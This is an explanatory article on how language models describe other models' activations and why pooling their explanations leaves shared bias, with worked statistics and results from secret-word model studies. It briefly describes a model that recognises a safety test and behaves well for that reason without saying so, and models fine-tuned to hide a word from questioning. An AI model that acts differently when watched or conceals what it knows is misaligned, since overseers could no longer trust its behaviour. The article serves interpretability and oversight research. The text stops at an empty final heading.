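# Why pooling many model explanations does not remove shared bias, and how such bias is detected

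## How language models describe activations, and how their descriptions are pooled

Researchers now often use one language model to describe the internal state of another. The describing model receives a record of that state and writes a sentence or short paragraph about it. Single descriptions are unreliable, so researchers collect several and look for what recurs. Pooling means combining these descriptions, whether by averaging, voting, counting repeated claims or checking whether any description mentions a given idea. It removes some kinds of error, and which kinds remain depends largely on how the descriptions were produced.

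A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used activations of 3,584 numbers each from Gemma-2-9b, a mid-sized open model. A person cannot tell from reading these numbers whether the token came from a recipe or a threat.

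People want activations described in words because a model's written output may leave out something its activations encode. A model could represent a conversation as a safety test and behave well for that reason, while writing nothing about tests. Developers who read only its text would miss this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that anyone can read a sentence, whereas earlier tools produce complex outputs that trained researchers still have to interpret.

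Researchers do not know in advance what an activation encodes, so they cannot simply mark a description of it right or wrong. One way around this is to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small, specialised dataset) to hint at a word the researchers know, without ever writing it. This is called a secret-word model. The model being examined is the target model, and a language model that turns its activations into text is a decoder.

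### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a decoder that answers questions. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 design by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, who trained language models to answer questions about activations from conversations.

Suppose the target is a secret-word model whose word is "moon". The researcher gives it a prompt such as "Hint me" and records the activations at one layer, for one token or for several. The researcher then writes a separate prompt for the oracle. This prompt states the layer number, contains one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and ends with a question, for instance "What is the secret word in this text?" When the oracle processes the prompt, the software adds each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, in one of the first layers. If h is the oracle's activation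 and v the one from the target, the new value is

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The oracle thus receives the direction of the target's activation, scaled to the length of its own. It then writes an answer one token at a time, as any chatbot does.

An ordinary language model handles such input poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on about one million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the tokens just before or just after the place where the activation came from. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence is positive, based on seven existing datasets. The remaining 64,000 concern system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts. The oracle is usually the same chat model as the target with a small set of added weights, so the two share all their other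 weights, as Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) note in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*.

Much of this training rewards recovering nearby text, so an oracle can answer a question by reconstructing the words around the activation and reasoning from them. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortcut text inversion. The resulting answer may be correct but contain nothing that a reader could not work out from the input. The training also did not teach the oracle to express doubt. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low, so a single answer does not indicate how reliable it is.

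### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together, both starting as copies of the target model. The decoder receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description in four or five short passages. The reconstructor has to reproduce the original activation from this description alone.

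Before training, the decoder has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut off a large number of texts at random points and asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then trained the decoder to produce these summaries from the target's activations at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Opus 4.5 received only the text, so its summaries are informed guesses about the activations, and the researchers write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness".

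The next stage is reinforcement learning. The decoder samples a description, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it, and the decoder receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the decoder's wording close to what it was after the first stage, which helps keep the descriptions readable and also preserves some of the style of the summaries.

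Researchers measure success by the reconstruction score, the fraction of variance in the original activations that the rebuilt ones explain:

reconstruction score = 1 − (mean squared distance between original and rebuilt activations) / (mean squared distance between original activations and their average)

A reconstructor that always returned the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A high score means that the descriptions carried enough information to rebuild the vectors. It does not mean that every claim in them is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the score compares vectors rather than claims.

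### Labels for sparse-autoencoder features

Automatic labelling is older and less direct. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 texts on which a single neuron of the small model GPT-2 was active and asked it to describe the pattern briefly. OpenAI, where they worked, released labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now label the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The one Kim and colleagues studied turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384. Each position in the longer list is a feature, which ideally stands for one idea, such as mathematics or misspelt words.

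Features come without names, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, use a language model to label them. They run a large body of text through the target model and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they pick 40 snippets of 32 tokens and mark the tokens on which the feature was active. A language model called the explainer then writes a label based on these snippets. To test the label, they give it to a language model that isn't shown the feature's activations and ask it to predict which of a new set of texts will activate the feature.

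The explainer works from examples chosen by the researchers and never receives an activation vector. Researchers commonly show it only the texts on which the feature is strongest. Paulo and colleagues instead sample from the whole range of strengths, while *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten of the strongest examples with five from each quarter of the range. The instructions also affect the explanation. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the explainer is told to give "the common pattern across all examples", which steers it toward a single pattern, although it is also allowed to report that the pattern is unclear.

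### The pooling rules in use

The simplest way to get several explanations is to ask the same question about the same activation repeatedly. The answers vary because language models choose each word partly at random. Torrielli and colleagues draw twenty answers from an oracle, reduce each to one word, and report the most frequent word, with its share of the twenty as a measure of confidence. Bauer and colleagues keep an answer only if a set share of the samples agree, for example eight in ten. In one of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues give ten sampled descriptions to another language model, which forms a hypothesis from them. Averaging is also possible with an NLA, because it can turn text back into vectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edit five sampled descriptions, convert the original and edited versions into activations, and average the five differences.

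Researchers also pool descriptions across tokens. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so an idea that the target represents at one token is often present at the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run their NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, count how many of the earlier positions repeat a claim made at the final one, and give more weight to claims that recur. Anthropic likewise reads NLA descriptions for themes rather than single claims. An oracle can take many activations in one prompt, but it then combines the evidence before writing, so the researcher gets a single answer and can't see where separate descriptions would have disagreed.

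Researchers can vary the wording of the questions they put to an oracle. Torrielli and colleagues ask three differently worded questions for every combination of 20 secret words and 100 prompts to the target, and compute their results over all 6,000 cases. In some of their tests, Karvonen and colleagues ask each yes-or-no question in three randomly chosen wordings. For the secret-word models, they instead wrote two questions, compared them on a separate set of prompts and reported the better one. This selection does not protect against a question that happens to suggest the right kind of answer.

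A researcher can vary feature labels by changing the examples or the explainer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* repeats the labelling five times, each time with ten texts drawn at random from the hundred on which the feature is strongest. Kim and colleagues compare labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Their software splits the labels into phrases, groups phrases of similar meaning and computes a consensus score between 0 and 1. A phrase counts in full if all three models contributed to its group, half if two did, and not at all if it stands alone. Kim and colleagues take the idea from qualitative research, where several people interpret the same material independently and researchers treat their agreement as a proxy for reliability.

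One pooling rule requires no agreement between descriptions. To detect whether a target model represents its situation as a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtain an NLA description for each of 50 random tokens from its response. They count the whole response as positive if a grading model finds a reference to testing in any description. This rule can catch an idea that the target represents only briefly, but one mistaken description is enough to trigger it. Adding descriptions therefore adds chances for a false positive, whereas a majority vote would reduce the effect of isolated mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the resulting figures to compare conditions, not as absolute rates.

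### Sampling noise and shared bias

Suppose a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, and its readings also vary by a few hundred grams depending on how its owner stands. If she weighs herself twenty times and averages the readings, the variation largely cancels out, but the average is still two kilograms too high because every reading contains that error. The readings look trustworthy because they agree closely. To find the error, she would need something other than more readings, such as a weight of known mass.

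The wavering corresponds to sampling noise, the error that differs from one explanation to the next and shrinks when researchers pool them. The two kilograms correspond to shared bias, the error that the pooled explanations have in common, so pooling does not remove it. Voting can give worse results than averaging, because when explanations lean moderately toward the same wrong answer, that answer may win nearly every vote.

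Whether an error behaves as noise or as bias depends on what the researcher varies between explanations, and every way of producing multiple explanations keeps something constant. For example, a leading question skews all twenty samples drawn with it. If the researcher rewords the question and the new versions do not carry the same suggestion, part of the error varies between samples, and pooling can reduce that part.

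| What the researcher varies | What the explanations still have in common |
|---|---|
| The random draw | The activation, the question, the decoder and its training |
| The token position | The decoder and its training, and most of the surrounding text |
| The wording of the question | The activation, the decoder, and whatever all the wordings presuppose |
| The examples shown to the explainer | The explainer, its instructions, and the rule for choosing examples |
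| The explainer model | Similar examples, and habits that the models acquired from similar training text |

Kim and colleagues treat their three explainers as independent, but they acknowledge the weakness in the last row, that agreement among explainers "may reflect shared biases", so they also test the labels against new texts.

Frequent words are one source of shared bias. Torrielli and colleagues explain that a generic word such as "secret" can take probability away from the word the target hides, and this happens in every sample. Salient examples can similarly bias feature labels. An explainer that is given only the strongest examples tends to write a crisp label that fits them, and Paulo and colleagues caution that such a label can fail to cover the rest of the feature's range.

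The wording of a question can also supply the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it gives an oracle a cue for building a plausible story, and they see it as an advantage that NLAs produce descriptions without such a cue.

A decoder may also report its own inferences as if they were the target model's. Anthropic's summary of the activation-oracle work gives a hypothetical example in which the target has represented several facts about a user but has not combined them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to infer user traits might draw that conclusion itself. Its answer could then be true of the user but false as a description of the target. Repeated sampling would offer little help, since the oracle could make the same inference each time.

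The remaining source of bias is the decoder's training text, which is the hardest to see from the outside. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the Opus 4.5 summaries their decoder first learned from inevitably introduce "unknown biases", which may include a tendency to make certain false claims. Bauer and colleagues criticize the question-and-answer data used to train the earlier oracles. Many of the questions concern details of a prompt that are hard to retrieve from the activations, so an oracle trained on them may have learned to guess.

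## What averaging and voting remove, and what they leave

A short calculation gives the error that remains after averaging. Suppose a decoder scores, from 0 to 100, how strongly an activation encodes the idea that the user is a child, and a researcher averages n such scores. Each score is the sum of the true value, a constant bias b, and a deviation that varies between scores. The deviations have mean zero and variance σ². Any two of them have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical.

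The error of the average is then b plus the average of the n deviations. Its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average. To find the variance, add up n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ², and divide by n²:

[nσ² + n(n−1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

expected squared error = b² + σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Only the term with n in it shrinks as the researcher collects more scores. The terms b² and σ²ρ stay, however large the pool.

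Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective sample size, which is the number of uncorrelated scores whose average would vary just as much:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

| Explanations pooled, with ρ = 0.3 | Effective sample size | Share of the variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 44% |
| 20 | 3.0 | 34% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 31% |
| No limit | 3.3 | 30% |

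At a correlation of 0.3, 20 explanations are equivalent to about 3 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The effective sample size does not depend on the bias b, so twenty scores with uncorrelated deviations count as twenty even if every score is ten points too high.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven model families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. A simulation in which the models erred independently gave about 94%. More elaborate ways of weighting the votes closed at most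 11% of the gap between the simulated and actual results, even when Kohli gave them the correct answers.

Pooling can still help when the effective sample size is small. The 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members. The formula is an approximation for such panels because, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it compares variances directly only if the judges' errors have equal variance.

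### Repeated samples from one activation

Once the activation, the question and the decoder are fixed, the decoder's sampled answers are independent draws from the same probability distribution. For that one activation, the correlation ρ between answers is therefore 0, and b contains all of the decoder's systematic error. With enough samples, a researcher can estimate the decoder's distribution as precisely as they like, but more sampling does not bring that distribution any closer to what the target model represents.

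The correlation appears when the researcher compares many targets. Suppose that the error of one sample on target t is b + u + e, where b is now the error common to all targets, u is an additional error specific to target t, and e is sampling noise. If u has variance τ² across targets and e has variance s², two samples from the same target share u but not e, so

ρ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

and the expected squared error of an average of n samples is b² + τ² + s²/n. This is the earlier formula with σ² = τ² + s². Someone who studies a single activation sees only samples that agree with one another. Someone who studies a hundred activations with known answers sees that the samples for some of them are all wrong together.

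In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this account explains agreement on wrong answers. They used ordinary exam questions rather than activations, but a decoder is also a language model, and researchers sample it in the same way. For each question, they had several runs of many sampled answers. When the most frequent answer in a run was wrong, they recorded the share of samples that gave it. They then used the other runs on that question to estimate how the model's wrong answers were distributed, and simulated independent draws from that distribution.

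For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions and competition mathematics. So a fixed preference for a wrong answer is enough to produce a convincing majority, without any interaction between samples. For GPT-4.1, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93% of the agreement on the science questions and 59 to 78% on the mathematics. The remainder might reflect preferences that shifted between runs, or the different way the GPT-4.1 data were collected. Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of data collection from differences between the models.

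One of their checks shows how badly average accuracy can mislead. They simulated the science questions as if GPT-4.1 were equally likely to answer each one correctly. The simulation predicted a wrong consensus in at most 0.6% of runs in three of four test settings, and in 8.8% of runs in the fourth. The observed share of wrong consensuses was between 42 and 60%. The model was reliably right on some questions and reliably wrong on others, and voting offers no protection on the latter.

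### Voting for the most frequent answer

A decoder applied to a secret-word model might name the true word in 30% of its samples and the same wrong word in 40%, with the other 30% spread over so many words that none of them is ever the most frequent. The researcher reports the most frequent word and tosses a coin if the top two tie.

| Votes | The true word wins | The wrong word wins |
|---|---|---|
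| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 30% | 70% |
| 100 | 11% | 89% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Each sample raises the true word's lead by one with probability 0.3, lowers it by one with probability 0.4, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. After n samples, the lead has a mean of −0.1n and a standard deviation of about 0.83√n. At 20 samples, the mean is −2 and the standard deviation is 3.7, so the true word can still finish ahead by chance. At 1,000 samples, they are −100 and 26, and the true word practically never finishes ahead.

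The second row is the most likely to mislead in practice, because twenty samples are a common choice. Voting has made the output less noisy than a single sample but no more accurate. It has removed the scattered answers, which would have looked like obvious noise, and nearly all of their share has gone to the wrong word.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves a general version of this. If the most frequent answer leads the next by a margin γ, and m answers are possible, a vote over K independent samples returns the most frequent answer with probability at least

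1 − (m − 1)e^(−Kγ²/2)

The bound is loose for small K, but the shortfall shrinks exponentially toward zero as K grows. The bound does not depend on whether the answer is correct. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) likewise finds that the accuracy of a vote over very many samples depends only on how "deceptive" the question is, meaning how the samples divide between the right and the wrong answer.

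The same arithmetic is the best argument for voting. If the two percentages are swapped, so that the true word gets 40% and the wrong one 30%, the vote is right 70% of the time with 20 samples and over 99.99% of the time with 1,000. Voting can therefore be almost perfect even when the decoder is wrong in most of its samples. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) reports that Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by up to 18 percentage points by taking the majority over sampled answers. Whether voting works depends on whether the decoder gives the true answer more often than any other for that activation, even if only by a small margin.

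Different models can also make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### What jury theorems assume

The classic argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a jury choosing between two options, such as guilty and innocent. If the jurors err independently and each is right with the same probability, above one half, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the jury, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. This limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes approaches each juror's probability of being right.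 If that probability is below one half, the same law implies that the majority becomes almost certain to be wrong as the jury grows.

Jurors who vote in secret may still not vote independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same witnesses and share a language and habits of thought. Evidence that misleads one of them probably misleads the others. Similarly, decoder samples don't influence each other, but they share an activation, a question and trained weights.

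One remedy is to consider the votes separately for each possible state of the shared influences. Holding those influences fixed makes the votes independent again, as a decoder's samples are for a single activation. But the theorem then requires jurors to be right more often than not in every such state, including those in which all the evidence is misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension, because holding more shared influences fixed makes independence more plausible but competence less plausible.

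A theorem by Dietrich and Spiekermann (2010) does not require jurors to be competent in every state. It requires only that, for any given amount, a juror's chance of being right is at least as likely to exceed one half by that amount as to fall short by it. Majorities still become more accurate as they grow, but their accuracy converges to the probability that the shared influences favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side, so even large crowds are fallible.

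Suppose a decoder answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 80% of samples for seven activations in ten, and in 20% of samples for the other three. A single answer is right 62% of the time. A majority vote over a very large number of samples is right for the first seven and wrong for the other three, so voting cannot raise accuracy above 70%. Across activations, the correlation between two samples' errors is 0.32, close to the value in the table above.

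Pooling can even reduce accuracy. Suppose the decoder is right in 90% of samples for 60% of activations and in 20% of samples for the rest. A single answer is then right 62% of the time, but a vote over a very large number of samples is right only 60% of the time. The vote gains some accuracy on the easy activations but loses more on the difficult ones, where it discards the occasional correct samples.

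Later work describes the dependence between voters in several ways. Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, used the correlations between pairs of voters. In 1993 he published a theorem, which Dietrich and Spiekermann generalize, that treats voters as interchangeable, meaning that shuffling them changes no probability. This assumption holds exactly for repeated samples from a decoder, because their order makes no difference. Kaniovski (2008) shows that positive correlation lowers the competence of a jury of equally able members, and that adding members to such a jury can make it less competent up to a certain size and more competent beyond it.

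Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, shows that a suitable voting rule converges on the truth despite correlation, provided the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. This condition might hold in a large society, where most pairs of citizens have little to do with each other. It does not hold for repeated samples, because the thousandth sample has as much in common with the first as the second does. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that, in a model of voting where one shared factor raises or lowers every voter's chance of error, the majority's error never falls to zero, however many voters join.

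Whether additional voters contribute new information matters more than how many there are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts jurors who interpret one body of evidence with doctors who each run a separate test on a patient. The doctors add information, but they may still err together if something in the patient's physiology disturbs every test. Sampling a decoder again on the same activation only adds another interpretation of the same evidence. Recording activations on new prompts adds evidence about the target, but the same decoder still interprets all of it.

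### Counting a concept if any explanation mentions it

Some researchers report a concept as present if at least one of k explanations mentions it. Let f be the probability that a single explanation mentions a concept the target does not represent. The probability that none of k independent explanations does so is (1−f)^k, so the rule gives a false positive with probability

1 − (1−f)^k

If samples are independent and each has a 12% chance of containing a false mention, the chance that at least one does is 40% with 4 samples and 72% with 10. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pooled 50 descriptions. Keeping false positives at 5% across 50 independent descriptions would require a rate of about 0.1% per description.

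True mentions accumulate in the same way. Suppose an explanation mentions the concept 30% of the time when the target does represent it. At k = 4, the rule detects the concept in 76% of cases, with 40% false positives. That gap is 36 points, compared with 18 for a single explanation. At k = 10 the figures are 97% and 72%, and at k = 50 the rule nearly always reports the concept, whether or not the target represents it. With these rates, the gap is widest at four or five explanations and narrows with each additional one.

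Correlation affects this rule differently from an average. If the 12% comes from a few targets for which every sample contains the false mention, the rate stays at 12% for any k. If half of the targets have a rate of 24% and the other half a rate of zero, the overall rate rises to 33% at k = 4. For repeated samples, the true rate therefore lies between f and the figure given by the formula for independent explanations. But when shared errors keep the rate low, the remaining false positives are the hardest to catch, because further samples from those targets repeat the claim.

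Requiring a majority has the opposite weakness of rejecting true claims. With five explanations and the same two rates, the false mention appears in at least three only 1.4% of the time, but the true one does so only 16% of the time. In a very large pool, a majority threshold keeps only the claims that the decoder makes in more than half of its samples, so a true concept that it mentions 30% of the time will not pass.

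### The argument from independently seeded explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, argues explicitly for trusting claims that recur. Li studies patterns in tables of data, such as which bank customers close their accounts, not model activations. But Li collects written explanations from a language model and keeps the claims that most of them share, so the argument would also apply to decoders if it is sound.

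Many models can fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call the collection of such models a Rashomon set, and Li extends the idea to explanations. A single explanation may reflect an accident of how it was produced, so Li generates many. A language model paraphrases one initial prompt, and a separate run starts from each version. In each round of a run, the software hides a random 20% of the columns, and the model writes an explanation of the outcome, predicts outcomes from it, and revises it after seeing its mistakes. After the runs, further prompts split the explanations into single claims, group those with the same meaning, and keep any claim that appears in more than half of the explanations.

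Li reasons that an accident of one prompt should appear only in the run that used it. Li therefore trusts a claim much more if it is shared by many "independently seeded" explanations that each predict the outcome well than if it depends on a particular version of the prompt.

Comparing real support with accident is fair, but it leaves out a third possibility. A claim may also recur because the language model has a prior bias towards it, whatever the data show. Suppose that 40 of 50 explanations say that customers with high balances tend to leave. Suppose also that a run would make this claim with probability 0.1 by accident, 0.8 if the data support it, and 0.8 if the model is merely biased towards it. The 50 explanations are then more than 10²⁹ times as likely under real support as under accident. But they are equally likely under real support and bias, and another thousand explanations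 would not change that.

The runs are "independently seeded" only in the sense that each has its own prompt wording and its own sequence of hidden columns. The wordings are all paraphrases from one prompt and keep its meaning. Within each of Li's main experiments, one language model writes all the explanations (GPT-4o for the two smaller datasets, Qwen3-30B for the large one), and every run learns from the same records. Varying the seeds makes the runs independent given this shared prompt, model and data. Recurrence would be evidence of truth only if the runs' errors were also independent, and different seeds do not ensure that.

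Li anticipates the related objection that the final explanation is itself a single explanation and can fail on unusual data like any other. Li replies that the region where any one explanation is wrong shrinks as the set grows. This holds if the explanations are wrong in different places. A majority vote is wrong wherever more than half of the explanations are wrong, so if they are all wrong about the same customers, the region does not shrink.

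Accuracy at predicting clicks on a live-streaming platform rose from 75.5% with one explanation to 76.5% with ten and 77.1% with fifty, and a hundred gave no further gain. Li attributes the plateau to a consensus that has stabilized. Accuracy would level off in the same way as sampling noise averaged out, whether the remaining consensus was true or partly a shared mistake. Repeating the experiment with other language models, from two families, gave accuracies between 76.7% and 77.3%. This is reassuring about the predictions, but similar accuracy does not show that the models made the same claims or that those claims were true.

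Li also checked explanations on synthetic credit scores, where a known formula linked four features to the score. The explanations' ranking of the features by importance nearly matched the formula's, with a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence that the method can recover a simple relationship, but weaker evidence against presumption, because the formula lowers the score for missed payments, credit inquiries and heavy use of credit, as most people would expect from the features' names alone. A formula that reversed one of these effects would be a harder test.

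The method's advantage is its feedback from known outcomes. An early explanation in the live-streaming experiment included the claim that users with expensive devices were more likely to click. After the model received its wrong predictions, it dropped the device requirement, and accuracy on 1,000 held-out records rose from 66.8 to 74.7%. Comparing explanations with each other might never have exposed the error, since other runs could easily have started with the same claim. Researchers who pool a decoder's descriptions can use Li's majority rule, but they usually lack this feedback because they do not know what the activation encodes.

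### Why agreement cannot reveal shared bias

Consider again a yes-or-no question, and a decoder whose samples are correct with probability p. If one answer leads the other by d votes, *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that the leading answer is right as

1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)^d)

When the decoder is right with probability p = 0.7, an eight-to-six majority is right 84% of the time. When p = 0.3, the same majority is right 16% of the time, and a unanimous vote of fourteen is right about seven times in a million. The researcher can estimate from the level of agreement how far p is from one half, but cannot tell whether it is above or below, because a decoder that is right 70% of the time produces majorities of each size as often as one that is wrong 70% of the time.

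The same holds for longer answers and for scores. A pool of samples shows how often the decoder gives each answer, but those frequencies would be the same whether the true word was the first on the list or the second. If the researcher compares average scores across many targets, their spread reflects both real differences between the targets and differences in the decoder's bias, and the researcher cannot separate the two from the scores alone.

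Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If no answer gets more than 40% of a large pool, the decoder is right in at most 40% of its samples for that activation, whatever the correct answer is. A researcher can therefore reject single answers as unreliable without knowing the correct one. Agreement does not show that answers are reliable, because samples can share the same error. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same company, though *SynthAVE* measured a lower correlation across model families (0.34) than within them (0.53).

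Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items. Equally accurate but independent judges would have been right on 99.99% of these. The nine were right on 90.9% and all gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 29 items. Because the votes on those 29 were identical to the votes on the 290 correct items, Kohli could tell them apart only by using labels that 100 people had given each item.

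## Hidden words: votes among repeated answers and words that appear for every model

Activations do not come with labels like the ones Kohli used, but models trained to hide a secret word provide a known answer. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes 20 such models, made from Gemma-2-9B using a guessing game like the board game Taboo. Another language model wrote conversations in which an assistant hints at a common noun and a user guesses wrongly or asks for another hint. The researchers checked that the noun never appeared, then fine-tuned one copy of Gemma for each word. Each copy had to infer its word from the hints, and it learned not to write it. Direct questions never made any model reveal its word, and prompts designed to trick the models succeeded in only 2.4% of attempts.

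Researchers can grade a decoder on these models by checking whether its answer matches the hidden word. Text inversion can't supply the answer, because the word is not in the text. Torrielli and colleagues add that an oracle without activations would receive the same prompt for all 20 models, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. An oracle that always answered "moon" would be right every time for one model and wrong for the other 19, so a researcher who tested only the "moon" model would think it worked perfectly.

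Cywiński and colleagues tested 20 models on ten prompts each and compared single guesses of the hidden word with the most frequent guess. When a separate language model guessed the word from the target's hints, 54.5% of single guesses were right, and the most frequent guess was right for 80% of the models. When the guess came from the most active sparse-autoencoder feature, 12% of single guesses were right, and the most frequent guess was right for only 10% of the models. At least one of the ten sparse-autoencoder guesses was right for 35% of the models, but someone who did not know the word would still have to find out which guess was right.

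### Agreement as a measure of confidence

In the original test by Karvonen and colleagues, the oracle named the secret word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Torrielli and colleagues asked whether a researcher could tell which answers were right. They tested four oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-3-27B, on the same 20 words. Each method produced an answer and a confidence for 6,000 cases per oracle. Between 17% and 65% of the answers were right, depending on the oracle and the method.

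The first of the five methods uses the probability that the oracle assigned to the answer it wrote. The second uses agreement among 20 samples. In the third, the oracle rates its own confidence from 0 to 100. The fourth also asks about confidence, but computes the probability the oracle assigns to each of five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high". The fifth, called forced choice, computes the probability of each of the 20 candidate words as the answer and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

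Confidence scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measure calibration error by sorting the answers into ten bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving bins with more answers more weight. They also report how well each method separates right from wrong answers, measured as the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing at random would score 0.5, and perfect separation would score 1.

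| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among twenty samples (temperature 1) | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Number written by the oracle | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

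The ranges cover the four oracles. When the oracle has to write its answer freely, agreement is the safest choice because its largest calibration error is smaller than that of any of the other three free-text methods.

However, voting only removed the noise that random sampling had added. It was no more accurate than a single answer written without randomness, by taking the most probable token at each step. On Qwen3-8B, the most frequent word was right in 28.5% of cases with three samples, 37.1% with ten and 40.2% with twenty, while the single answer was right in 41.4%. On the other three oracles, the vote of twenty was also between zero and three points below the single answer.

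The level of agreement depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. On Gemma-2-9B at temperature 0.3, the vote was right in 22% of cases, and the average gap between agreement and accuracy was 61 percentage points. At temperature 1.75, the vote was right in 20% of cases, but the gap was only 4 points. The oracle and the activations were the same at both temperatures, but the samples were more spread out at the higher one. Agreement therefore can't be read as a probability until it is calibrated against something outside the samples.

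Torrielli and colleagues choose the temperature using a few labelled words, which come from secret-word models whose words they treat as known. They pick the temperature at which average agreement on these words is closest to accuracy, then measure the calibration error on the remaining words. With five labelled words, the error on Gemma-3-27B was 0.124, compared with 0.135 at temperature 1 and 0.117 at the best temperature. Tuning can reduce the error more on Gemma-2-9B, where it is 0.18 at temperature 1 and 0.04 at the best temperature.

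Tuning corrects the average level of agreement but cannot show which majorities are wrong, and the oracles' accuracy differs greatly between words. On Qwen3-8B, the vote was right in 83% of cases for "moon" and 12% for "rock". On Gemma-2-9B, the vote was wrong in all 300 cases for "wave" and in all 300 for "song". Each set of 300 covers a hundred prompts and three wordings of the question, so a further vote over the 300 results would also fail.

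Torrielli and colleagues had the same difficulty when they fitted four standard formulas that convert raw confidence into calibrated confidence. For the probability of the written answer on Qwen3-8B, the best formula cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.02 in tests on new cases with the same words. When they fitted the formulas on ten words and tested them on the other ten, the best one cut the error only from 0.17 to 0.13.

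The confidence number the oracle writes gave no useful signal. On Gemma-2-9B it was 100 in practically every case, and on Qwen3.6-27B it was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to chat models' tendency to state high confidence whether or not they are right. The five fixed labels worked better. "Very high" was the most probable label in nearly every case, but its probability varied between cases, and this variation helped predict whether the answer was right.

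### Generic words that compete with the answer

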